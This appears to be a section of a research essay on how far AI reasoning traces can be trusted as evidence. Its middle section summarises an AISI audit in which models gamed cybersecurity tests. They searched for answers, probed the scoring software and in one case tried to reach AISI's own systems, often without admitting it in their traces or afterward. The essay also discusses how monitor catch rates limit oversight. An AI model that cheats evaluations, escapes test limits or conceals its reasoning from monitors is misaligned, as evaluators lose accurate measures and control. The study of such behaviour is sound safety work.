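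*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) uses model traces to build a Q-matrix, a table of the skills that each test item requires. A language model solves the items and labels the skill behind each step, and the researchers compare those labels with outside criteria. As in think-aloud studies, the researchers treat the steps as data to code rather than as a transparent record of thought. A valid solution can show which skills are enough to solve an item, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. But it can't show that students need those skills, since they may solve the item differently.

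### Cheating on AISI's cybersecurity tests

The most careful published audit is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, using only the methods the rules allow. Cheating means using other methods, such as searching the internet for the solution, attacking the machine that runs the test, or probing the scoring software.

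AISI used a language model to read each model's full record of reasoning and actions and label any cheating. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert.

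The traces were a poor guide to this behavior. Models often didn't reason about the cheating action, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it determines how much to write before each step. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the trace analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. Asking the models afterward was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

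AISI did more than read traces, and it treats its figures as lower bounds. But it estimated what the monitor misses from cheating that people had already spotted, and undiscovered cheating may be harder to spot. AISI also reports no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat. If the monitor misses a larger share of the attempts by more capable models, the reported rate could stay flat while the true rate rises, as in the audit of two generations. Measuring the monitor's catch rate separately for each model would settle this.

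AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. That claim is better supported than one based on traces alone, because a command to attack the scoring software appears in the log whether or not the model explains it.

### Are imperfect traces better than none?

Nwadike and colleagues argue for using traces because the same correct answer can come from reasoning, familiarity or memory, so a score alone is weak evidence of how the model reached it. They compare a model to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason without speech but needed a device to let others follow his reasoning. Researchers generally can't look inside the network instead, because developers of frontier models rarely share the weights. Nwadike and colleagues think researchers should measure and improve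 the faithfulness of traces rather than give up on imperfect ones. They ask researchers who use traces as evidence to test and report whether the traces reflect what the model relied on.

They also use a version of Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning. Their version concerns problems that keep growing, so it doesn't identify which items in a fixed benchmark are too long for a particular model to solve without doing so.

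Critics can argue that a plausible trace is worse than no trace, because a tidy solution, such as one of the loan model's traces, may lead readers to believe they have seen the method, whereas with only a score they would know it was unknown. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This concern grows as models become harder to monitor, a trend that OpenAI expects to continue.

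Part of the disagreement comes from using traces for different purposes. Korbak and colleagues recommend reading them to catch misbehavior, alongside other safety methods, and accept that some will go unnoticed. A monitor that catches 40% of bad actions can be very useful for this. If a model misbehaves ten times and detections are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. But a benchmark reviewer who wants to certify that the model solved an item honestly has only one trace, and with the same 40% catch rate, the absence of a warning is weak evidence of honesty.

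The critics are right about readers who take a clean trace at face value. In the audit example, those readers would treat a 14% chance of a shortcut as zero. Readers who have measured the catch rate still learn something from a trace, and they can learn a lot from one that contains an admission of a shortcut. Without that measurement, nobody knows how far to discount a clean trace, so it is better to report the score and say that the method is unknown.

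Other evidence of how a model solved an item is often better than the trace. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts a system's actions, outputs and other evidence toward its monitorability, as well as its reasoning. Some benchmarks provide such evidence automatically. One AIME problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. It is hard by hand but easy with a short program, and a log of tool calls would show whether the model had used one. A multiple-choice science question produces only a trace and a letter, so reviewers have to create other evidence by changing the question and asking again.
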